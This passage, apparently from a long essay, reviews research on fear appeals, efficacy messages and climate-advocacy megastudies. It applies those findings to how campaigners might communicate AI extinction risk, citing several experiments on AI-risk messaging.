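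The third difference is between depicted and felt fear. Witte's extended parallel process model concerns how frightened people feel, but the meta-analyses classify messages by how frightening researchers meant them to be. Experimenters measured fear in only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples, where the messages raised it by one standard deviation (d = 1.00). We don't know how frightened participants were in the other 177. If a bare warning did not scare people much, the model would not predict defensive reactions, so their absence would not count against it.

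Measuring fear more often might not resolve this, because fear may not drive behaviour directly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, discusses the psychologist Roy Baumeister's view that emotions mainly give people feedback on what they have done. For example, a driver who is frightened while overtaking near a bend learns not to overtake there again. On this view, fear changes behaviour through the lesson people draw from it, so their fear during a film may not predict how they drive afterwards.

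### The dispute over backfire

After the 2015 analysis appeared, its co-author Dolores Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances" under which fear appeals backfire. The article describes claims that such appeals are futile or even dangerous as "bold", and cites Kok and Ruiter among those who make them. Its authors think fear appeals consistently work and efficacy statements make them work better.

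In their response, *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) said that confronting people with the harm their behaviour causes leads them to change only under "specific, rare circumstances". Like Witte, they argued that threatened people become defensive when efficacy is low.

They also objected to the quality of the evidence. Peters and colleagues had already blamed the inconsistent findings on flawed methods, and said that proper tests showed the interaction between threat and efficacy that theory predicts. They concluded that communicators should use threats only when pilot studies show that the intervention also raises efficacy.

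Malouff (2018) summarises the case against fear appeals in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*. The argument is that no convincing experiment shows they work on people who doubt their ability to change, and that smokers doubt their ability to quit. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists Malouff's paper as one of seven commentaries on the same article. In another of the seven, White and Albarracín answered that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

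Both sides think threat messages work better when paired with efficacy messages. They disagree about what happens without the efficacy message, and so about whether someone with no convincing remedy to offer should use fear. Kok's group would advise against it, while Albarracín's group would expect a smaller benefit but no harm.

The evidence against backfire is weaker than Albarracín's summary suggests. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no category of message, action or audience for which the average effect was significantly below zero, but individual warnings could still have done harm. The team attributed 85 per cent of the variation between samples to real differences rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.29, this much variation would put roughly a quarter of them below zero. Bigsby and Albarracín, who used many of the same experiments, attributed only 23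 per cent of the variation to real differences, which would make harmful warnings rarer.

In an experiment by Keller on condom use, the more frightening message strengthened intentions among people who already used condoms regularly (d = 0.66). It weakened them by about as much among people who did not (d = −0.68), although it included an efficacy statement. Only 61 people took part in the two comparisons, so this could be chance. If the pattern is real, the message helped people who hardly needed it and put off those it was meant for, and an average effect close to zero hid that harm.

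There is therefore little support for the claim that bleak warnings generally backfire, or for the claim that they never do. Nobody has shown that whether they backfire depends on including an efficacy statement.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

Most of these analyses group response efficacy and self-efficacy together or look at only one of them. Bigsby and Albarracín set out to separate them. They used 84 of 821 manuscripts, all of which compared a fear appeal with a weaker message or none, measured intentions or behaviour, and described what the message said about efficacy. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31. More than half of Tannenbaum's samples were also in this analysis, so the two analyses are not independent.

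Fear appeals that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not say whether it works. Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no detectable difference, with an average effect of 0.29 when messages included this statement and 0.31 when they did not. Combining the two kinds of statement had no significant extra effect.

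This is awkward for people who warn about AI. Few people doubt that quitting smoking reduces the risk of cancer, so response efficacy is easy to establish for smokers, even though quitting is hard. With AI, almost anyone can write a letter or go to a meeting, but it is far from clear that doing so would lead to a treaty, or that the treaty would keep AI under control. A campaigner can truthfully say that writing takes five minutes, but saying so seems to add little. Telling people that writing will work seems to help, but there is weaker evidence that it will.

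Bigsby and Albarracín end by recommending, "Always include positive response efficacy information." Someone promoting a vaccine that works can easily do this. A campaigner whose remedy is unproven can do it honestly only by making a more modest claim, as in ending B, or by finding a better remedy. None of the meta-analyses compares modest claims with confident ones, so they do not show how much less persuasive a careful speaker would be.

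There are also reasons not to dismiss self-efficacy. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied it independently of response efficacy. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues' table, the effect of threat on women's exercise in that experiment was:

- 1.42 with no efficacy message
- −0.11 with a message about self-efficacy
- 0.75 with a message about response efficacy
- 1.22 with both

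None of the theories predicts that a warning alone would do best. Each comparison included only 40 people, so chance probably accounts for some of the pattern. Bigsby and Albarracín add that self-efficacy statements may have been less convincing than statements about response efficacy.

A message about self-efficacy may also fail to make people feel more capable. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues that checked whether interventions had raised perceived efficacy. It covered fear appeals and other ways of changing how people see a risk. Interventions that raised only perceived response efficacy had an average effect of 0.38, while those that also raised perceived self-efficacy averaged 0.98. These figures are uncertain because they come from only eight and seven studies respectively, but they suggest that feeling able to act could matter a great deal,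 even if telling people they can act does not.

### Publication bias and later reviews

Journals may be more willing to publish experiments that find an effect, which would make a meta-analysis overstate the effect. Small published studies would then tend to show larger effects than big ones, because only large effects reach significance in a small study. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such pattern, and the average effect was no higher in journal articles (0.28) than in dissertations and conference papers (0.32).

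Bigsby and Albarracín used similar checks and also a statistical model that estimates how much selective publication has distorted the results. One version of the model detected signs of bias, but correcting for it never lowered the model's initial estimate of 0.25 below 0.24.

These checks concern the average effect of fear appeals, not whether selective publication has exaggerated the benefit of adding efficacy, which is the question that matters for the argument for hope. A researcher who crosses threat with efficacy and finds the predicted interaction has a neater result to publish than one who finds nothing. If null results go unpublished, the average effect of fear could be accurate while the interaction looks too large. Peters and colleagues' result would be especially vulnerable because it averages only six studies, so one or two missing ones could noticeably change it.

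More recent work has not filled the gap on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour, by Sato and Takasaki, showed people a flipchart about tetanus vaccination, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

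### The premise, restated

The first premise was that a fear appeal moves people to act only if it also persuades them that action will work. The six factorial experiments support this premise, but the larger analyses do not, at least for attitudes and intentions. None of the analyses establishes that a warning without an efficacy message usually backfires.

Nearly all of this evidence also concerns health and personal safety. About 80 per cent of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were on health topics, and the effects varied widely by subject. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about the environment and society averaged 0.06. The strongest version of the premise that the evidence allows is therefore:

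1. When the danger is a personal one, a fear appeal usually has more effect if it also persuades people that the recommended action will work, and without that belief it may not change their behaviour at all.

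## Does the finding carry over to dangers that only collective action can reduce?

Fear appeals work better for cancer than for the environment, possibly because smokers who quit get most of the benefit themselves. Someone who writes to a representative about carbon emissions or AI does all the work herself but gets a tiny share of any benefit, and she would get that share even if other people wrote instead.

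### One letter among millions

Suppose that a letter raises the chance of an AI treaty by one in ten million, and that the treaty would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by ten percentage points. These numbers are invented. The letter then makes its writer safer by

1/10,000,000 × 0.1 = 1/100,000,000

Suppose a woman's letter lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 100 million. She may run a larger risk than that by crossing the road to post it. But across eight billion people, the letter saves 80 lives on average. She therefore has almost no reason to write if she cares only about her own survival, but a very good one if she cares about everyone's. Rogers and Witte mostly wanted to explain how people protect themselves, so their theories fit self-interest better than concern for everyone.

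People who care about everyone can still free-ride, which means leaving the work to others and enjoying the result. Suppose a council will grit the paths on an estate if at least 100 of its 200 households sign a petition. If a resident thinks each of the other 199 households is as likely to sign as not, her signature has about a 6 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. If she thinks each is 70 per cent likely to sign, that chance falls to about one in a billion, because the petition will almost certainly succeed without her. The chance is about as small if she thinks each is only 30 per cent likely to sign, because the petition will almost certainly fail.

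Collective efficacy therefore differs from the belief that one's own contribution matters. A neighbour who tells residents that the petition is bound to succeed raises their collective efficacy but removes their best reason to sign. Many will sign anyway, because others expect it or because they like to be on the winning side. Quitting smoking doesn't have this problem, because a smoker has more reason to quit the more certain she is that quitting works.

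Success is also harder to see. A smoker who quits may soon notice that she coughs less. Someone who campaigns against a global catastrophe may wait decades, and if the catastrophe never happens, she can't tell whether the campaign prevented it. Listeners therefore have little experience they can use to check a speaker's claim that campaigning works.

People do vote, march and sign petitions, so they must have motives that a theory of self-protection leaves out. Different researchers had attributed climate activism to social norms, identification with a group, distress, hope or collective efficacy, but they had tested these explanations separately and on different kinds of action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these explanations in one experiment.

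### The largest test of climate advocacy

A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. Goldwert and colleagues invited researchers and campaigners to propose exercises to get people to take collective action on climate change. An advisory board ranked a shortlist of 31 of the 60 proposals without knowing who had written them. The team then tested 17 exercises on 31,324 US residents, with about 1,740 people in each group. One of the 17, writing a letter to a child about one's efforts for the climate, had done well in an earlier megastudy and served as a benchmark. Most exercises took about five minutes. A control group watched a video on how to tie knots.

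Afterwards the participants had several opportunities to act, which the team grouped into three main kinds of advocacy:

- Public advocacy was signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, and promising to talk about climate change and attend a march.
- Political advocacy was signing a petition, writing to a representative, and promising to support climate-friendly politicians.
- Financial advocacy was donating to environmental groups and promising to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels.

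The team scored every answer from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores within each group. A gain of 10 points therefore means that the average rose by a tenth of the scale, not that 10 per cent more people took action.

The exercise on collective efficacy and emotional benefits raised public advocacy by 10 points (d = 0.30) and political advocacy by 6 (d = 0.16), more than any other exercise did. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, participants answered questions such as whether donating to activist groups helps to tackle climate change, and those who said no read "Wrong!" Participants learned that the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, had helped to get climate policies into a major US law, and that marches can influence regulations. They also read that 80 per cent of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, though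 many people assume only 60 per cent do. Finally, they recalled or imagined making friends through climate action, and read that taking part could make them happier.

Participants read that certain tactics work, that most other people agree with them, and that activism is enjoyable. They did not read that the world would solve climate change, which is closer to the usual idea of a hopeful message. They also read very little about the danger, though most Americans have heard a great deal about climate change. Efficacy messages about health did little when the threat was low, so a similar exercise about AI might do much less for people who have never thought of AI as dangerous.

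The table shows the results for this exercise and for those most relevant to fear. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant even before correcting for the large number of tests.

| Exercise | Public | Political | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | +10 | +6 | +6 |
| Binding moral foundations (nature as pure and sacred) | +8 | +5 | +6 |
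| Misperception correction: risks (costs to households) | +7 | +5 | +4 |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Global health threat | +5 | +2* | +4 |
| System justification (protecting the climate as patriotic) | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| Guilt-based collective responsibility | +2* | 0* | +2* |

The first exercise's lead over the moral one was small enough to be due to chance. The first exercise did best among Democrats, while most of the exercises had little effect on Republicans.

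### Promises, letters and money

Much of this advocacy consisted of promises, which people make readily in surveys. Even in the control group, which had seen only material about knots, 65 per cent were likely to commit to attending a climate march. The order of the tasks mattered nearly as much as the best message. People were 8.8 points less likely to take an action when it came on the eighth page than on the first, and the drop was steeper for letters and donations.

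Those two outcomes are the most informative, because participants had to do something. The moral exercise raised donations most, by 7 per cent of the maximum (d = 0.18), although participants were giving away the research team's money. The patriotic exercise did best on letters, which the team delivered to representatives. By Goldwert and Vlasceanu's figures, about 34 per cent of the control group wrote a letter in favour of climate action, compared with about 39 per cent after the patriotic exercise, 38 per cent after the collective efficacy exercise, and 37 per cent after the exercise that combined threat with efficacy.

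Even these gains may be smaller than they look, because people dropped out at different rates. About 20 per cent of the control group left before reaching the tasks, compared with about 12 per cent of the collective efficacy group. The published standard errors imply that the letter analysis included everyone who started, so anyone who had already left counted as not writing. Among people who reached the tasks, about 42 per cent of the control group wrote letters, compared with about 44 per cent for the patriotic exercise, 43 per cent for collective efficacy, and 42 per cent for threat with efficacy. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

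That comparison is also flawed, because a dull video about knots may have driven away impatient people and left a control group unusually willing to write letters. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears. But an experiment in which nearly twice as many people left one group as the other is weak evidence that a message about collective efficacy makes people write to their representatives.

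Dropout affects the main results too. Goldwert and colleagues found much the same ranking when they reweighted the data to correct for it. But among people who finished the survey, after adjustment for demographics, the collective efficacy exercise raised public advocacy by 7 points instead of 10, and political advocacy by 3 instead of 6. In the most extreme cases that dropout could produce, the exercise's effect on political advocacy ranges from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 12.

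The team contacted participants again two weeks later. Only about a quarter responded, and the exercises had no detectable effect on them. With so few responses, the follow-up could have missed a modest lasting effect, so it is unclear whether the effects lasted. This uncertainty matters more for a campaign, which needs people to keep taking part, than for a clinic offering a single injection.

### Efficacy and the pleasure of taking part

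Goldwert and Vlasceanu ran another experiment to separate the effects of the winning exercise's two main parts. They divided 1,986 new participants into five groups. One read only that climate action is effective, and another considered only its emotional benefits, such as friendship and happiness. Two groups got both parts, one with a writing task and one without, and the control group watched the knots. This time the researchers measured only intentions.

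The table compares the groups with the control group, in points. Figures marked "about" come from subtracting one published difference from another.

| Intention | Efficacy only | Emotional benefits only | Both, no writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend a climate march | about +2 | about +2 | +8.5 |
| Move money out of fossil-funding banks | +4.3 | about +2 | +7.7 |

Efficacy alone significantly increased people's willingness to move their money, but not their willingness to march. The two together increased both. They also raised the proportion of people willing to share a climate video to about 45 per cent, from roughly 31 per cent in the control group.

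For moving money, the combined effect is close to the sum of the two separate effects. For marching, it is about twice the sum, though with roughly 400 people in each group this could be chance. If the difference is real, free-riding may explain it. People can enjoy a stable climate without marching, but they have to go on the march to make friends there. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups seldom get people to contribute to a shared goal without some benefit only for those who contribute. Friendship is such a benefit, and people may need it as well as the belief that marching works.

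This matters for the argument for hope because its first premise concerns only the belief that action will work, and that belief may not be enough when the danger is collective. Goldwert and colleagues' analysis of the main experiment gave efficacy beliefs the larger role, but it relied on beliefs that participants reported after the tasks. Writing a letter may itself have led participants to believe that letters work.

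### Whether any of the messages used fear alone

Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior member of the team, drew the broad conclusion that scaring people into action "doesn't work" for collective action (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). Like many people, Vlasceanu had assumed that fear was necessary.

The experiment could not have established this, because none of the 17 exercises relied on fear alone. Four of them dwelt on the danger, and all four also gave people something to do:

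- In the exercise on threat, injustice and efficacy, people read about stronger hurricanes, droughts and heat waves that would hurt children, the old and the poor most. They then read that collective action and innovation could prevent this.
- In the health exercise, people read that fossil fuels could kill millions by 2050, and then that individuals and groups have the power to reduce the harm.
- In the exercise on household costs, people learned how climate change could affect their bills, income and health care. They then saw a list of actions and read that all of them help.
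- In the moral exercise, people saw polluted air and burning sequoias in national parks and rated their own disgust. They then read an urgent call to fight climate change.

All four exercises increased public and financial advocacy, and three also increased political advocacy. The exercise on threat, injustice and efficacy is the closest to the fear appeals that Witte recommends. It raised public advocacy by 6 points (d = 0.19), political advocacy by 4 (d = 0.11) and financial advocacy by 4 (d = 0.13), but had no detectable effect on promises to fly less or eat less beef. It did less well than the exercise on collective efficacy and emotional benefits, which is some evidence that cheerful messages work better than frightening ones, but no evidence that frightening ones don't work.

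The moral exercise comes closest to a warning without an efficacy claim. Its published description includes a call to act but no statement that acting would succeed. The exercise still came second on public and political advocacy and did as well as any other on financial advocacy. But it was meant to arouse disgust and a sense of loss more than fear, and the phrase "we must fight before it is too late" at least implies that there is still time.

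A fair test would vary threat and efficacy independently, as the factorial health experiments did. Goldwert and colleagues instead compared finished messages. Their results can help a campaigner choose between those messages, but do not show which part of a message produced its effect, or whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy.

### Do dire climate messages backfire?

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, two of the three designers of the exercise on threat, injustice and efficacy, also produced the best-known evidence that dire climate messages backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they argued that these messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly. To keep that belief, people doubt the messages, and so become less willing to act on climate change.

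Their first experiment measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world and how sceptical they were about global warming, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change people's belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how they had 45 people unscramble sentences online. Half were given sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half were given sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail".

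The result is close to what would support the argument for hope. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism if it presented the problem as unsolvable and reduced it if it presented the problem as solvable. But the two experiments had only 142 participants in total, and a sample that small can easily produce an interaction by chance, particularly one that applies to only part of the audience.

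In 2021 Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues proposed to repeat the 2011 work with 6,860 people. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they said that the original studies were underpowered and that public opinion had changed. The paper's summary gives no results, so we can't tell from it whether the finding held up. Campaigners should not treat the 2011 result as established, since the people who reported it think it needs checking.

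Evidence in the other direction is also shaky. An experiment published in 2018 found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and become more willing to take part in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found neither effect.

The best large-scale evidence on a very bleak message comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), which tested 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message, labelled "doom and gloom", was meant to arouse negative emotions. An article on Resilience quotes a passage that offers no remedy and tells readers worried about polar bears and rising seas that they are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

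This message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other message did, by 12 per cent according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Sharing information was also one of the collective actions in Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, so Vlasceanu's earlier study is evidence against the claim that fear does not work for collective actions. The evidence is only modest because people share alarming things for many reasons and sharing takes a second or two.

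Other messages did better on other outcomes. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased support for climate policy most, and making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it most. Participants could also do a tedious task to have trees planted. None of the messages increased the number of trees they planted, and about half reduced it. The effects on belief and policy support were small and came largely from people who were not sceptical to begin with.

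### How much short messages can do

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect little effect. The researchers first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted the plan before they collected the data, so they could not drop disappointing results unnoticed.

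Six of the ten messages changed more than one attitude, by 1 to 4 points, but none increased donations. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, whereas Goldwert and colleagues found large differences between the two parties. The most persuasive messages also changed several beliefs and feelings at once, so Voelkel and colleagues could not tell which of these changes had persuaded people. The same problem applies to any claim that a climate message works because it gives people hope.

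Donations rose in Goldwert and colleagues' experiment but not in this one, perhaps because five minutes of reading, rating and writing does more than a short text. Goldwert and colleagues also tested more messages, and the best result out of 17 will tend to be inflated by chance, although they applied a correction for this. Campaigners usually have a headline, a speech or a short video to work with, so they can probably expect effects nearer to those of Voelkel and colleagues.

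Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, report more encouraging results. Among people who believe in climate change, several of the messages in their tournament increased action and information sharing. One problem the researchers wanted to address is that people underestimate how many others care about climate change and so keep quiet about it, which makes concern seem rarer still. Correcting this misperception is a truthful way to raise collective efficacy, provided that others really do care.

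Loh and Ren warned that the messages might backfire among people who deny climate change. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) put the people they had excluded for disbelief back into the data. They found no backfire, and neither political ideology nor belief in climate change altered the effects. But few of the participants denied climate change, so they could have missed a harmful effect on deniers.

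On the whole, the climate experiments support telling people that collective action works. People who hear this promise to do more, and may actually do slightly more. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that a frightening message about a collective danger moves people only if it also persuades them that action will work. None of the megastudies varied threat and efficacy independently, and the doom and gloom message got people to share information even though it did not appear to promise success.

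None of these studies measured whether the actions achieved anything. Goldwert and colleagues have some reasons to think they could. Officials tend to underestimate public support for clean energy, which letters might correct. Over a quarter of the fossil fuel projects that met public resistance were later cancelled, suspended or delayed, though some may already have been in trouble. Vlasceanu and Goldwert told The Stanford Daily that the bigger question of when collective action changes outcomes remains open.

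### Hope and complacency

A person who hopes a problem will be solved may conclude she can leave it to others. Whether hope has this effect depends on what she is hopeful about. Suppose she thinks the chance of avoiding a disaster is 40 per cent if nobody campaigns and 60 per cent if many people do. Her hopefulness depends on how high these numbers are, but the case for campaigning depends on the 20-point gap between them. The table shows how four pieces of news might change her estimates. Again, the numbers are invented.

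| What she hears | Chance without a campaign | Chance with a campaign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Experts already have the problem in hand | 80% | 85% | 5 |
| Campaigns like this one have won before | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| It is probably too late | 5% | 6% | 1 |

The news about experts makes her the most hopeful but gives her much less reason to campaign, while the news about past victories makes her a little more hopeful and gives her more reason to campaign. The last row shows why campaigners are right to worry about despair, since a listener who thinks the disaster is coming whatever anyone does has no reason to campaign either.

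In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested something like the second row of the table. They gave people an optimistic or a pessimistic account of the world's progress in reducing carbon emissions. The optimistic account made people more hopeful, but it also made climate change seem less of a risk and left them less distressed. They were also less motivated to help reduce emissions than people who had read the pessimistic account. Motivation was much more strongly correlated with distress than with hope.

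This need not contradict Goldwert and colleagues, whose most successful exercise was also upbeat, because the two messages made different claims. Hornsey and Fielding's readers learned that emissions were coming under control, which suggests that the world can manage without their help. Goldwert's message was instead about collective efficacy. Participants learned that marches, letters and donations get results, which suggests that their help is needed.

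Surveys point to the same distinction. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues asked Americans what made them hopeful or doubtful about climate change. A common reason for hope was that other people were acting or becoming more aware of the problem. The researchers distinguished constructive hope, the belief that people will rise to the challenge, from false hope, the belief that God or nature will take care of the problem without human help. Constructive hope went with stronger support for climate policies and more readiness to take political action, and false hope went with less of both.

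Doubt also came in two kinds. People who doubted that humanity would do enough were more supportive and politically active, while those who thought humans could not affect the climate at all were less so. A speaker who admits to the first kind of doubt therefore won't necessarily discourage everyone.

In *Hope and climate change* (2012), the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala had found a similar pattern among teenagers and young adults. Those with constructive hope, based for example on trust in their own and other people's efforts, reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, while those whose hope rested on denying the problem's seriousness reported less.

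Marlon's and Ojala's findings are correlations, so they do not show that giving people constructive hope makes them act. Activists spend time with other activists, which alone could convince them that people are rising to the challenge. People who deny a problem can also be expected to do little about it. The surveys are more useful for showing that a single question about how hopeful people feel would group those most likely to act with those least likely to.

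The guidance on AI in the first section mixes the two kinds of reassurance. PauseAI's treaty precedents are a reason to think that campaigning for a treaty might work. The Center for AI Safety suggests mentioning government testing, which may comfort a frightened listener, and she should know about it if it is happening. But it also gives the impression that the people in charge are dealing with the problem, so a speaker who exaggerates the testing to keep people active could give them a reason not to act.

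## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

The closest test of hopeful framing for AI is a master's dissertation by Johanna Roniger at Oxford, who randomly divided 1,200 Americans into three groups that each read an article and a fourth that served as a control. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because humans lose control of them. The fearful article described only the risks, much like ending A. The hopeful article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

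The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 per cent of people who read the fearful article gave the existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. They were also only a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. If a warning without hope mainly drove people into denial, the fearful article should not have raised these ratings.

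The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were also slightly more inclined than the control group to look for more information and start a conversation about the risks.

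Under Witte's model, the mixed article should have worked best, because it was the only one that combined a strong threat with reassurance about a remedy, but it didn't come first on either policy. This is a weak test of the model because most of Roniger's questions were about opinions, and people can support a new agency without doing anything to bring it about. The hopeful passages also described what other people were doing about the risks, which is closer to the news that experts have the problem under control than to the claim that campaigns like this one have won before.

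Roniger also examined why the hopeful article did well on regulation. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would be effective, and they found the article more credible than the fearful one. These two beliefs explained at least part of the result, whereas feeling hopeful did not seem to. People who felt more afraid were more supportive of both regulation and a pause, while people who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause. This fits the distinction between hope as an emotion and efficacy as a belief. But the emotions and beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who already favour regulation may be more likely to believe it works.

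Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each condition used only one article, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would miss a true difference of d = 0.15 more than half the time. The similar results for regulation therefore don't show that the three articles work equally well.

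In a 2025 experiment on Americans, Abel Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, and his colleagues also compared negative and positive messages, but about AI's effects on the environment. Negative messages increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidising it. Positive messages increased support for subsidies and made people more interested in buying appliances that use AI. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. So negative messages can change people's views on AI policy, at least when the danger is familiar.

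### Which danger to talk about

Most of the other researchers varied the topic of the message, not its emotion or what it said about efficacy. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from present problems. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits.

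Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more afraid of a catastrophe, and people remained concerned about present harms. But they worried much more about biased decisions and job losses than about extinction, whatever they had read. The experiments measured worry but not action, so they don't show whether the extra fear would lead anyone to act.

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public opinion on AI, did ask about action. In October 2025 they ran the message test reported in *From catastrophic to concrete* with two colleagues from other organisations, one of them the Centre for Future Generations. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the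 least. In the simplest form of scoring, a message that people pick as best 20 times in 100 and as worst 35 times scores −15.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups. They ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. For jobs and children, messages that stressed the risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or used an emotional story.

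This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. A message could come last even if it moved nearly everyone, as long as the others moved them slightly more. The study also had no control group, so all 18 messages might be better than no message, or none of them might be.

People may also be poor judges of what would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial in which researchers first asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, and people said they preferred gentle, polite ones. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent instructions paired with images of climate damage got the best response. The response was measured in clicks on advertisements, which take little effort but are still actual behavior.

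Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its randomised trial in March 2026 tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults, including arguments about environmental damage, job losses, surveillance and human extinction. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which a member of the organisation wrote for climate campaigners, reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and that extinction came last. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

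Social Change Lab scored the topics on an index from 0 to 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index must be relative, since a score of 100 can hardly mean that everyone who read about the environment was willing to act. If each score is a percentage of the best result, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. But if the index combines rankings on several questions, the gap between 100 and 14 could reflect a small difference in what people did. The index is therefore better evidence for the order of the topics than for the size of the differences between them.

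Even the order of the arguments in the middle of the ranking is uncertain. If each person read one argument, about 300 people read each one. With roughly a quarter of people signing, two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The two tests gave similar results mainly for extinction, and job losses ranked much lower here than in the American test, which did not include the environment as a theme.

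Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety, which suggests that anger is not always a sign of fear control. But this result is a correlation, and anger has limits as a tool. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports research in which outrage helped petitions spread but did not bring them more signatures.

These topics differ in how frightening they are, but people who read about environmental harm may also have found it easier to imagine a campaign succeeding. If so, part of the environment's lead was due to efficacy, even though the experimenters varied only the topic. ZNetwork's article points out that a data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, and that elected officials can refuse both. Its example is Zeewolde, a Dutch town where Meta abandoned a planned data centre in 2022 after residents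 and their allies in parliament opposed it.

Some critics object to choosing topics this way. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He thinks such messages have already given people an exaggerated idea of the environmental damage that data centres do. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. The consultancy Teneo has also had arguments about AI tested. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) reports the randomised test, which was part of research that surveyed 2,004 British adults.

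The rankings may already be out of date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people learned in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, after a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention. The American and British tests both took place before this, when fewer people had heard that experts take the danger seriously.

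### A bleak talk and a real incident

One small study has tested the blunt message that MIRI prefers. In March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

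The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

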